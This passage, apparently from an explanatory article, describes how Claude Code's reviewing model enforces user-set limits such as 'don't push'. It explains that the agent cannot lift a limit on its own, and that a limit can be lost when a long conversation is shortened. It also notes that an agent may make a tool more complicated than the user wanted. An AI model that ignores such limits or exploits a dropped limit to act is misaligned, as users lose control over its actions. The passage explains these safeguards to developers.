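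Users can set their own limits by writing, for example, "don't push", which tells the agent not to upload its changes to a shared copy of the code. The reviewing model then blocks matching actions until the user lifts the limit in a later message, and the agent can't lift it by deciding that a condition has been met. The reviewing model looks for these limits in the conversation each time, because Claude Code doesn't store them as rules. A limit can therefore be lost if the software shortens a long conversation to save space and removes the message that contained it.

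Anthropic advises anyone who needs a firm guarantee to add a formal rule that denies the action in every mode. This works for a hard constraint that the software can recognise as a particular command, but not for most soft goals. A developer can write a rule against uploading code, but she can't easily write one that stops an agent from making a simple tool more complicated than she wanted. She has to keep reminding the agent of that objective and check the result against it.
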